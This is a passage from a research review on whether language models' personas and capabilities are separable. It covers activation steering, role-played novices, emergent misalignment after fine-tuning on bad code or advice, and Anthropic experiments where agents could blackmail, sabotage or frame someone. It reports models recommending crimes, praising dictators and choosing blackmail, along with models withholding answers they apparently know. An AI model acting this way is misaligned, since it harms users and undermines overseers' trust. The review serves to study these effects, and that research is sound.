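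| Model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron | 44.4% | 48.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0% | 38.5% |

The loss in Phi-4-reasoning is more than three times the largest gain. A multiple-choice test can evidently detect damage when the model has to write out its reasoning first, because an error in that reasoning can change the answer it chooses.

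None of these studies edits a frontier model. The largest model edited is Llama 3.3 70B, and Lu and colleagues call for tests on frontier, mixture-of-experts and reasoning models. The best evidence for independent editing covers small corrections towards a persona the model already has, in 32B and 70B models, on tests that mostly have short answers. In 7B to 9B models, the evidence suggests that using simple methods to make a real change of persona substantially damages capabilities. In larger models, nobody has shown a full change of persona that leaves performance on long, difficult tasks intact. Showing this would require a test that compares steering with prompting at the same level of the trait, with equally strong steering in a random direction as a control.

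## Is competence part of the character?

Some of the damage that steering does to a model's answers could come from portraying a character accurately. Playing a convincing doctor requires knowing medicine. Similarly, a model that gets worse at arithmetic while playing a four-year-old may be playing the part well, because a child that age knows little arithmetic.

Skill and speaker go together in the text that models learn from, much as vocabulary and reader do in audiobooks. During the first phase of training, a model learns to estimate

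P(answer | question, speaker).

A good prediction of what someone will say includes the mistakes they would make. For example, a professor asked "What is 7 × 8?" will most likely answer 56, while a four-year-old might say "a hundred".

But this training scores only the output. A model could write "a hundred" because it reasoned as a child might, which would mean the persona changes what the model can do while it plays the part. Or it could work out 56 and write "a hundred" anyway, which would mean the persona changes only what the model shows.

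### Roles that come with a level of skill

Several of the roles Lu and colleagues used imply a level of competence. On the first component of their persona space, the five roles nearest the Assistant end include the analyst in Gemma and Qwen, the evaluator in Qwen and Llama, and the researcher in Gemma. In Qwen and Llama, the amateur, the teenager and the procrastinator are among the five most extreme roles at one end of the second component, and Llama's five also include the fool.

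Lu and colleagues interpret the second component as running from collective to individual characters. The roles at its collective end include the swarm and the hive, which aren't associated with expertise, so the component isn't a scale of competence. In Gemma, the amateur is at the same end as the chef, the bartender and the playwright, opposite the theorist and the perfectionist, so the contrast there seems to be between informal and systematic characters.

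The role vectors also come from questions that mostly invite opinions, so the vectors can show that a model talks differently as a fool than as an analyst, but not whether it makes arithmetic mistakes when playing a fool.

### Directions for ways of solving a problem

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* comes closer to competence by treating eight stages of problem-solving as personas: interpreter, analyst, planner, solver, explorer, verifier, monitor and arbiter. For each one, the researchers computed the difference between the average for answers to an encouraging prompt and the average for answers to a discouraging one, such as "Do not plan or outline".

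They then computed the *effective rank* of the eight vectors, which measures how many independent directions contribute comparably to the variation. It would be 8 if all directions contributed equally and close to 1 if a single direction dominated. It was 3.74 in Qwen2.5-14B, 2.83 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 2.68 in Phi-4-reasoning and 1.85 in Llama-3.1-Nemotron, so the eight personas overlap a good deal. The paper calls solver and verifier nearly collinear, but this overstates their similarity, since their cosine similarity of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees.

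The activations' positions along these vectors helped predict whether the model would succeed. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a classifier that used them was correct about 75% of the time. But a classifier that used random directions did about as well, so the accuracy can't be attributed to the personas themselves. It is also doubtful that the vectors represent personas, because a persona is supposed to persist across everything a speaker writes, and one person interprets, plans and checks within a single solution. It is unclear, too, whether each vector is specific to its stage. When another language model labelled each paragraph of the reasoning with a stage, the vectors matched those labels better than a simple ranking of the stages by frequency in two of the four models, but no better in the other two.

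### Models that play children and novices

Prompts give a more direct test, because the researcher can assign a character and then count the right answers. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. In one task, a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child must say where the boy will look for it. Real three-year-olds often say the drawer, while most older children know that he will look in the cupboard.

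The simulated children gave more correct answers and more complex replies as their age increased. But GPT-4 often performed too well for the age it was simulating, and mostly solved the chocolate task even as a one-year-old. In one conversation, a simulated two-year-old correctly answered "Cupboard!", and a note after the answer called it a typical mistake for that age, so the model had tried to give a wrong answer and failed. Both tasks are famous, so the models may have been recalling what psychologists write about children.

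Milička and colleagues argue that what people call a model's capabilities are those of the persona it is playing. This is the strongest version of the view that competence belongs to the character. But they also accept that the model's design and training data set limits that no persona can exceed.

In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to answer 100 school mathematics problems as a strong student and as a weak one. The weak student's description listed typical difficulties and asked for realistic mistakes. In a further test, the models checked whether their answer suited the student's level and revised it. GPT-4o rated how differently the two students reasoned, from 1 (no contrast) to 3 (strong contrast). The table covers six of the models.

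| Model | No persona | Strong student | Weak student | Weak student, revised | Contrast before revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 78.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 94.0% | 79.3% | 49.7% | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.0% | 97.7% | 74.0% | 27.0% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 97.0% | 79.3% | 74.0% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 2.1 |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 2.7 |

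The strong-student persona scored about the same as no persona, so the usual assistant apparently already answers like someone who is good at mathematics. When playing the weak student, o1 hesitated, blundered and corrected itself, but its accuracy stayed at 99%.

For the other models, the score partly measures how well they followed instructions, because the prompt asked for mistakes. In early trials, a single sentence describing the student as below average did not change the output. With Claude 3.5, adding a description of the student's race raised the weak student's accuracy from 74% to between 88% and 90%. If the character's ability had determined the score, this description should not have changed it.

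Models also show skill when they are supposed to hide it. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the *competence paradox* and explains that a model can't unlearn a method on request, so its expert knowledge keeps shaping what it writes as a novice. *StudentSim* (2026) notes that simulated students differ systematically from real ones in how often they solve problems and what kinds of errors they make.

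*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated primary-school pupils, who made 3,339 remarks. Each pupil had a profile that listed what it knew and which misconceptions it should keep. Knowledge beyond the profile accounted for 36.5% of the departures from it in an addition lesson, 66.9% in a subtraction lesson and 55.4% in a science lesson. In another 8% to 12% of cases, pupils recognised their own misconceptions when they should not have.

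The team then repeated the same teacher's remarks from cases where pupils had been too competent. The remarks from the subtraction lesson led GPT-5.3-chat to depart from the profile 61.7% of the time when asked as single questions, and 70.0% to 90.0% of the time with the conversation included. Longer reasoning slightly lowered the rate for GPT-5.5 on single questions but slightly raised it in conversation. These figures exaggerate how often this happens in ordinary lessons, because the team had picked conversations in which a pupil had already slipped. Still, whenever a pupil uses a method it isn't supposed to know, the model must have had that method available while playing the pupil.

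### Do expert personas raise accuracy?

Telling a model "you are an expert" can't give it knowledge it didn't learn in training. It can raise a score only if the usual assistant persona performs below the model's ability, and the evidence suggests there is little to gain. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) retested a popular method called ExpertPrompting on reasoning benchmarks. The average improvement was 1%, which could easily be chance (p = .21).

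Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine models on 27 tasks. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, an expert persona helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks. They also varied the character's education, from "uneducated" to graduate level, and found that each step up raised performance by 0.7 percentage points on average. Over all five steps, that comes to about 3.5 points, far less than the gap one would expect between people with no schooling and graduates. The models evidently kept most of their knowledge when they played an uneducated character.

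Irrelevant details could affect accuracy more than education. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. This figure compares the model without a persona to the worst of twelve names or six colours, so it exaggerates the typical effect. But a drop that large can't reflect the character's competence, because a favourite colour has no bearing on mathematical ability.

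In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that expert personas lowered accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test from 71.6% to 68.0%, or to 66.3% with a longer description. On written tasks, which another model graded out of 10, the personas lowered scores by 0.65 points in coding but raised them by 0.60 in science and engineering. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to a more structured format rather than better facts. If they are right, a persona can make a model look more skilled than it is, just as a hesitant style can make it look less skilled.

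The role can also change a model's choices without changing its knowledge. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) told five medical models that they were an emergency physician or nurse, and asked whether patients should stay at home, see a doctor routinely or seek emergency care. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on emergency cases and fell by about 10 on primary-care cases. The role could produce this pattern by making the models recommend emergency care more often, without adding any medical knowledge.

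### Absent, withheld or masked

When a model scores lower under a persona, there are three possible explanations:

- The skill is *absent*: under this persona, the model never works out the right answer.
- The skill is *withheld*: the model works out the right answer but gives a different one.
- The skill is *masked*: the reply contains the right answer, but its style or format hides it from whoever is grading.

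Each predicts something different.

| Test | Absent | Withheld | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrade the reply for content alone | Score stays low | Score stays low | Score recovers |
| Look for the right answer in the activations | Not found | Found | Found |
| Offer four options, where guessing scores 25% | About 25% | Possibly far below 25% | Normal, if the choice is readable |

The last test works because a model has to identify the right option to avoid it consistently. The result is harder to interpret for characters who hold misconceptions, since a faithful portrayal would also choose a tempting wrong option more often than chance.

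Claude 3.5's score fell from 74% to 27% after it revised its work. It may have recognized correct answers and deliberately removed them, but careless revision could have had the same effect. The problems weren't multiple choice, so almost any change to a correct number would make it wrong.

Abdullahi and colleagues compared the option a model gave the highest probability with the option in its written answer. On primary-care cases, medical personas lowered the agreement between the two by about 20 points in some smaller models. Agreement would fall if the models withheld the option they had ranked highest, but it would also fall if they changed their choice while reasoning, as they may have done, since most of them write out their reasoning before answering. The persona could also have affected the probabilities, so they don't show which option would have ranked highest without it.

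Another approach is to undo the persona inside the model. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) replaced the outputs of individual components with outputs from a run under a different identity. Early MLP layers appeared to build up information about the persona, which attention heads in the middle layers then used. Replacing the outputs of some components largely prevented the persona from harming the model's reasoning, so the skill must still be in the weights. But replacing an output in an early layer also changes the later layers' computations, so the result can't show whether the model had worked out the right answer under the original persona.

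### Looking for the right answer behind a wrong one

The best evidence for withholding concerns beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models 15 historical personas, including Darwin, and tested false claims that people of the time believed, such as that light travels through an "aether". They scored the claims with a probe trained to tell true statements from false ones, where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

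Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character made it adopt the persona almost every time, but raised the probe's truth score for outdated claims by only 0.05, to 0.43. Claims that were accepted in the persona's era and are still true scored 0.86. When a user objected that many experts disagreed, the model stood by its outdated claims 14.2% of the time and by true ones 64.9%, and it often backed down without leaving the role. Prompting alone also changed the probe's scores very little. A more intensive character training method changed them more.

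This supports the view that the model withholds facts it knows, though skills may work differently. A model can represent a fact correctly whatever its character says, but it does much of a long calculation in the text it writes. If the character writes muddled steps, the model has to continue from them and may never compute the right answer. This could be one reason why o1, which reasons before it writes its visible reply, kept its full accuracy when playing the weak student.

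What a probe measures can also change during role-play. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed conversations in which a model claimed to be conscious or described itself as a god. The direction still separated answers to general science questions correctly, but it reversed for questions about the topic of conversation, so false answers registered as factual. This happened even though the team had trained the probe to withstand a simpler trick, in which the user declares "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers.

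The probe is least reliable on the topic of conversation, which for a model playing a novice is the problem it is working on. If the probe fails to find the right answer, the skill may be absent, or the model may represent correctness differently while in character. Testing the probe on general facts would not reveal this unreliability, because the model's representation of those facts did not change.

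A convincing test would train a probe to read the correct result of a calculation from the model's activations as it plays many characters, some of whom make mistakes, and then try the probe on a novice character it wasn't trained on. The test would also remove the persona from the later layers only. If the right answer then appeared, the earlier layers must have computed it while the model was still in character. None of these studies does this for a problem that the character gets wrong, so for skills, as opposed to facts, we still don't know whether the model in character fails to compute the right answer or computes it but doesn't give it.

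## Does training a skill change the persona, or training a persona change the skills?

Unlike steering, *fine-tuning* changes a model's weights, by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. A model stores its skills and its characters in the same weights, so training meant to change one could also change the other.

### Insecure code and bad advice

In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked about things unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. As Nadaf recounts, 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the requests presented the same code as material for a security course, so the insecure code alone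 can't explain it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct answers in the same subjects did not make the model malicious, so the change came from learning to do the task badly rather than from practising it. However, the researchers tested only for malicious, illegal or unethical answers and would have missed smaller changes of character.

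The effect also appeared when a reasoning model, o3-mini, learned by trial and error from a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may have drawn on something the model already represented. One of the models trained this way mentioned having a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

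### What bad examples suggest about their author

Nadaf contrasts two explanations for why training on a narrow task changes unrelated behaviour. The *accumulation* account is that the weight changes that help with the task happen to affect other behaviour too. The *inference* account is that the model treats the training examples as evidence about who wrote them.

Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that its character is helpful and 1% sure that it is hostile. A hostile programmer leaves an unexplained security hole in 90% of programs, and a helpful one in 10%. By Bayes' rule, each insecure program multiplies the odds of a hostile author by nine:

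odds after n programs = (1/99) × 9ⁿ

After three programs, the odds are 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. If a teacher asked for insecure code, the two programmers would write it equally often, so the odds would stay at 1 to 99. Fine-tuning doesn't literally do this calculation, but the example shows how the same code could change the persona in one case and not in the other. The link between code and persona would come from a correlation in the training text, as when a reader's vocabulary identifies them in an audiobook.

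If the inference account is right, the model should represent the hostile character before fine-tuning, and activating that representation should be enough to cause misalignment.

### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder:

1. They trained the autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, which gave 2.1 million features.
2. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.
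3. They steered the original model with each of these, and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.
4. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction, which reduced their misalignment.

The strongest feature, which the team named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to persona-based jailbreaks. Among the models the team examined, the change in this feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

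Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. The effect of a persona change on accuracy may therefore depend on the persona.

Training on only about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to produce insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Its malicious persona had almost disappeared while some of its habit of writing insecure code remained, so the two must be at least partly separate.

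A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activity fell most during fine-tuning on bad data. Reactivating some of them re-aligned the misaligned models, but suppressing many of those most effective at this had only a limited misaligning effect on the original model. Fine-tuning on bad data thus seems to weaken the usual Assistant as well as strengthen a hostile character.

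### Replications and counter-evidence

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the experiment on four open-weight models with 7B to 27B parameters. After training on harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice in the same fields. Steering a single feature in an aligned version of Gemma 3 27B raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62%.

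The team also steered three of the models with random features from the set that fine-tuning had shifted most. At their best settings, the random features caused at most 0.2% misalignment on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen by their meaning. But only a fifth of the features chosen by meaning caused misalignment. The size of a feature's shift during fine-tuning did not predict which ones would, so a feature can evidently change along with the persona without controlling it.

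Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. Perhaps a model has to be trained to answer as the character, rather than just on text about it, though the phrasing of machine-written text could also explain the difference.

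Nadaf tried to prevent the change by removing the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Removing the persona directions only after training cut misalignment by 36%. But removing them during training also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the training subject, and its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to 0. That would make sense if giving reckless advice is part of the reckless persona. However, the misalignment and bad-advice scores both come from the same judge's alignment ratings, so a general rise in those ratings would have produced the same result. Nadaf did not test the model's general capabilities.

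The original contrast between insecure and educational code does not always replicate. In Nadaf's 14B model, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on educational code, the opposite of the expected order. Nadaf also cites Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who report that emergent misalignment mostly does not appear in open-weight models. The advice datasets seem to cause more misalignment than the code, as they also did in Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o experiments.

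### Training a character and testing its skills

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) started from the persona instead. They trained three small models to adopt each of 11 characters. For each character, they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model answered questions in character, and they trained the small model to favor those answers over its own. They then trained it on reflections and conversations it had generated in character.

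They tested three of the characters on five benchmarks: "flourishing" (candid and concerned for humanity), "loving", and "misaligned" (gives subtly harmful advice). The table shows percentage scores on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Model and test | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
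| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |

Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by about seven points, with a standard error of 1.2, after training on either of the two kind characters. Maiya and colleagues overlook this drop when they conclude that only the misaligned character noticeably lowered capability. Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose by more than ten points for both kind characters. Since the two characters had nearly the same effect, the cause is probably something their training has in common.

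The misaligned Qwen lost 19 points on TruthfulQA but less than one on MMLU, so it seems to have kept its knowledge and become more likely to choose falsehoods. The misaligned Llama lost 13.5 points on MMLU. Its instructions were to give misleading answers, so we can't tell from this loss whether it lost the knowledge or still has it and gave wrong answers as instructed.

### Ten adapters and a control

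*Persona Cartography* (2026) adapted this method to the Big Five personality traits and added a control. The team trained ten *adapters* for Llama-3.1-8B, one to raise and one to lower each trait. An adapter stores the change to a weight matrix W separately, as ΔW, so researchers can scale several changes and add them together:

W_new = W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + …

A negative s reverses the change. The control adapter had the same kind of training, but with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits.

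Each adapter shifted its own trait more than the others, with little or no loss on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Stronger changes caused larger losses. When the team applied five adapters at once, MMLU scores mostly held up to a combined strength of about 2, where 1 is a single adapter as trained. Beyond that, losses became much more likely, though they varied with the choice of adapters. Larger models, up to 32B, lost less, but the team tested their capabilities only on MMLU.

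These results suggest that a moderate change of personality needn't disturb the weights these benchmarks depend on, but they don't show that the adapters change only personality. When a user wrongly objected to a correct answer, even the control adapter changed how often the model apologised almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did.

The weights show a similar side effect. Adapters that raised a trait and adapters that lowered it changed the model in partly opposite directions, but all ten also moved it the same way along one other direction. Opposite personalities likewise shared some effects when Chen and colleagues edited neurons. Shifting the adapters along the shared direction was meant to improve them, but it also removed the personality traits, so even a change common to all ten adapters was hard to separate from the traits.

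### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

A dispute about friendly models also centres on the lack of a suitable control. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the replies in 1,617 conversations in a warmer style and fine-tuned five models on them. Error rates on factual, medical and disinformation questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. MMLU and GSM8K scores stayed about the same, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Training two larger models on replies rewritten in a cold style caused little or no harm, so Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the extra errors to warmth.

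Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models on a larger set of similar conversations, using either the original replies or warm versions of them. Training on the original replies lowered scores just as much. Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score fell from 39% to 25% with the original replies but rose to 41% with the warm ones. On the three question-answering tests that both studies used, the warm models scored on average within half a point of the models trained on the original replies. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short test questions.

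Both results could be correct for their own experiments. The cold-style control used 32B and 70B models, which may withstand fine-tuning better than the 8B Llama and Qwen models in the second study. A language model also rewrote the cold replies, which might have improved them.

Shi and colleagues' own data still contain evidence against warmth. In another experiment, they trained models on questions closer to the tests, using replies that were either always warm or adapted in tone to the subject. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, always-warm training lowered the three models' scores from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. Training with the adaptive tone gave 42%, 51% and 62%. Mathematics scores changed by no more than four points. Here warmth mainly affected whether the models contradicted their own beliefs, which a test of knowledge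 wouldn't detect.

### Does a trained character carry over to new situations?

If a model uses one representation of its character everywhere, training the model to behave well in one setting should improve its behaviour in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. In their test scenarios, the model acts as an agent that could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

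Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations similar to those in the test reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3%, or 1% with more data. But training on these test-like cases did not improve the model's behaviour in separate audits.

Training on a different dataset, in which the assistant gave careful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, produced about the same rate with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model never had to act in these examples, but it behaved better as an agent and did best in the audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have) and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The gains from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning,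 so further training doesn't necessarily undo a character.

The model also misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This supports the idea of a shared character that some situations activate more than others. But Kutasov and colleagues suspect the advice data works because it teaches ethical reasoning, which is as much a skill as a trait.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This conflicts with Kutasov and colleagues' findings less than it seems to, because they also found that the most obvious training transferred badly, and succeeded by choosing data for its breadth and explanations. Lindsey describes what often happens in practice, based on the team's experience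 rather than a single controlled experiment. Narrow effects would suggest that a model can learn separate habits for separate situations without changing any representation those habits share.

We can't tell which of these has happened from good behaviour in the training situations alone. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could receive identical alignment fine-tuning and still adopt different values, depending on the documents they had trained on beforehand. A model can also change internally before its behaviour changes. When only 5% of the training data was bad, Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, though the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

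## Do perpendicular directions show that persona and capability are separate?

Fine-tuning a character into a model can lower its scores on tests of skill. In *The Geometry of Persona*, Wang (2025) claims to avoid this by steering the model instead. According to Wang, personality and intelligence occupy distinct subspaces, so a developer can add a character to a model like a plug-in. Wang says personality representations are "largely orthogonal [perpendicular] to reasoning vectors" and that steering along them causes "negligible degradation in general intelligence benchmarks". None of the other studies of persona directions makes as strong a claim.

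### How Wang's system works

Wang's system, the Soul Engine, learns to recognise characters from their lines:

1. It joins three randomly chosen sentences by one character and runs them through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 24 layers. The final layer gives an embedding of 896 numbers.
2. A small network learns to give similar outputs for samples from one character and different outputs for samples from different characters.
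3. A linear map, W, learns to predict five scores between 0 and 1 from the embedding, one for each Big Five trait. The "correct" scores come from another language model, which rated each character from a full profile.

Wang draws the sentences at random so that the system learns a character's manner instead of its subject matter. But any subject a character keeps returning to will turn up in most samples, so it can still help identify the character.

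Training reduces the sum

L = L_identity + λ₁ L_scores + λ₂ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The last term is the orthogonality penalty. W has one column for each trait, so WᵀW is a five-by-five table of the dot products between trait directions. The penalty is zero when every trait direction has length 1 and each of the ten pairs is perpendicular. It therefore encourages the openness direction to be perpendicular to the neuroticism direction, but no part of it involves reasoning. The penalty could be zero even if the model also used the openness direction for arithmetic.

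The penalty doesn't apply directly to the steering vector either. Wang makes the steering vector for a villain by subtracting the average embedding of neutral text from the average embedding of the villain's lines. This difference uses all 896 numbers and doesn't involve W. Wang also describes the base model as frozen, although the training changes its last four layers.

### What the experiments measured

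| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The system predicts traits with about 99% accuracy | A mean squared error of 0.0113 |
| Personality is geometrically distinct from reasoning | A two-dimensional plot of 1,000 embeddings, coloured by openness |
| Steering doesn't destroy the model's logic | A map of "villainy" and "sanity" at different layers and strengths |
| Scores on intelligence benchmarks barely fall | None |

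The 99% appears to be 1 minus the squared error of 0.0113, so it isn't a measure of accuracy. The square root of 0.0113 is 0.106, which means a typical prediction misses by about a tenth of the whole scale. Whether that is good depends on how much the characters' scores vary. If the scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, guessing the average every time would give a squared error of 0.083, about seven times the system's. If they had a standard deviation of only 0.15, guessing the average would give 0.0225, about twice the system's. Wang doesn't report the spread, or whether the test characters also appeared in training. If they did, the system could identify a character and reproduce its five scores from the training data.

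Wang made the plot with t-SNE, a method that places similar embeddings close together in two dimensions. It doesn't preserve angles, so it can't show that two directions are perpendicular. The smooth change in colour shows that the embeddings carry information about openness, which is what Wang trained them to do. Wang also never computed a reasoning vector to compare with the personality directions.

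The map comes closest to testing capability. Steering worked best around layers 14 to 16, where the model became villainous and its "sanity", a measure of coherence, stayed high. But a model that stays coherent may still become worse at mathematics. Wang gives no benchmark scores for the model with or without steering, so the claim that steering preserves intelligence is unsupported. Wang acknowledges that the result may not hold in models with 70B or more parameters, but the separation of persona from reasoning is still a hypothesis even for the 0.5B model.

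### How small a cosine does chance produce?

If Wang had computed a reasoning vector and found a cosine near zero, the result would still need a baseline, because almost any two directions in a large space are close to perpendicular. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, derive how close. Take a fixed direction and a random vector w of length 1, in a space of n dimensions. We can rotate the space so that the fixed direction is (1, 0, …, 0), which makes the cosine equal to w₁, the first entry of w. The squares of all n entries add up to 1, and no entry is special, so the average of w₁² is 1/n. The average of w₁ is zero, because positive and negative values are equally likely. The typical size of the cosine is therefore

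1/√n

For 4,096 dimensions this is 1/64, or about 0.016. For the 896 dimensions of Wang's model it is 0.033.

By this standard, some directions that researchers call nearly perpendicular are more alike than expected by chance. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a persona vector and the Assistant Axis this way, but their cosine was 0.10 in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model. None of the paper's comparisons with random vectors gave a cosine above 0.05.

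A random vector may be too easy a baseline, though. Researchers compute persona directions from activations, which vary much more along some directions than others. If most of the variation lay in 100 dimensions, two unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.1, and the figures above would be unremarkable. A fairer baseline would use vectors computed in the same way for unrelated properties, or from the same examples with their labels shuffled.

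### Who decides what counts as perpendicular?

Angles also depend on the *inner product*, the rule used to calculate them from pairs of vectors. The usual rule is the dot product, but Park and colleagues point out that training doesn't single it out. Transforming a model's word vectors by an invertible matrix A and its final activations by the inverse transpose of A leaves the dot products between the two sets unchanged, so every output stays the same.

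Two models can behave identically on every input even though the angles between their read-out vectors differ. Suppose one model has the read-out vectors (1, 0) for persona and (0, 1) for a fact, which are at 90 degrees, and its activation is (h₁, h₂). Its read-outs are h₁ and h₂. A second model has the read-out vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are at 45 degrees, and its activation is (h₁, h₂ − h₁). Its read-outs are also h₁ and h₁ + (h₂ − h₁) = h₂.

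Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. This is useful for relating probes to steering vectors, but it can't provide evidence that persona and capability are separable, because it starts from that assumption. They estimate the inner product by *whitening*, which rescales the space so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction. Golechha and colleagues found that whitening makes nearly everything look perpendicular. Joy and sadness came out roughly perpendicular, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. So did made-up categories of unrelated objects, such as toasters, penguins and submarines, and even concepts in a model with untrained word vectors.

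Ordinary angles may still be meaningful. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular under the dot product. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that how freely vectors can be transformed depends on where they are in the network. Inside an attention head, the model compares two sets of vectors, and one set can be multiplied by any invertible matrix without affecting the output if a matching change to the other set cancels it. This doesn't affect the residual stream, where most studies measure persona directions. Yao and colleagues argue that even there, a researcher should show that an angle is stable across training runs before treating it as more than a property of one set of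 weights.

### Perpendicular parts share one length

Even a push that is exactly perpendicular to everything the model needs can weaken it. In most current models, each layer first *normalises* the activation, which rescales it to a standard length. Let h be the activation and v a perpendicular push that is t times as long. By Pythagoras,

‖h + v‖ = ‖h‖ √(1 + t²)

Dividing by this length gives

(h + v)/‖h + v‖ = (1/√(1 + t²)) · h/‖h‖ + (t/√(1 + t²)) · v/‖v‖

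The original part of the activation shrinks by the factor 1/√(1 + t²). If the push is as long as the activation, t is 1 and the factor is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Suppose a read-out is perpendicular to v and, before the push, gives a score of 3 in favour of the right answer. As before, the chance of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

| Length of push, relative to activation | Original part remaining | Score | Chance of right answer |
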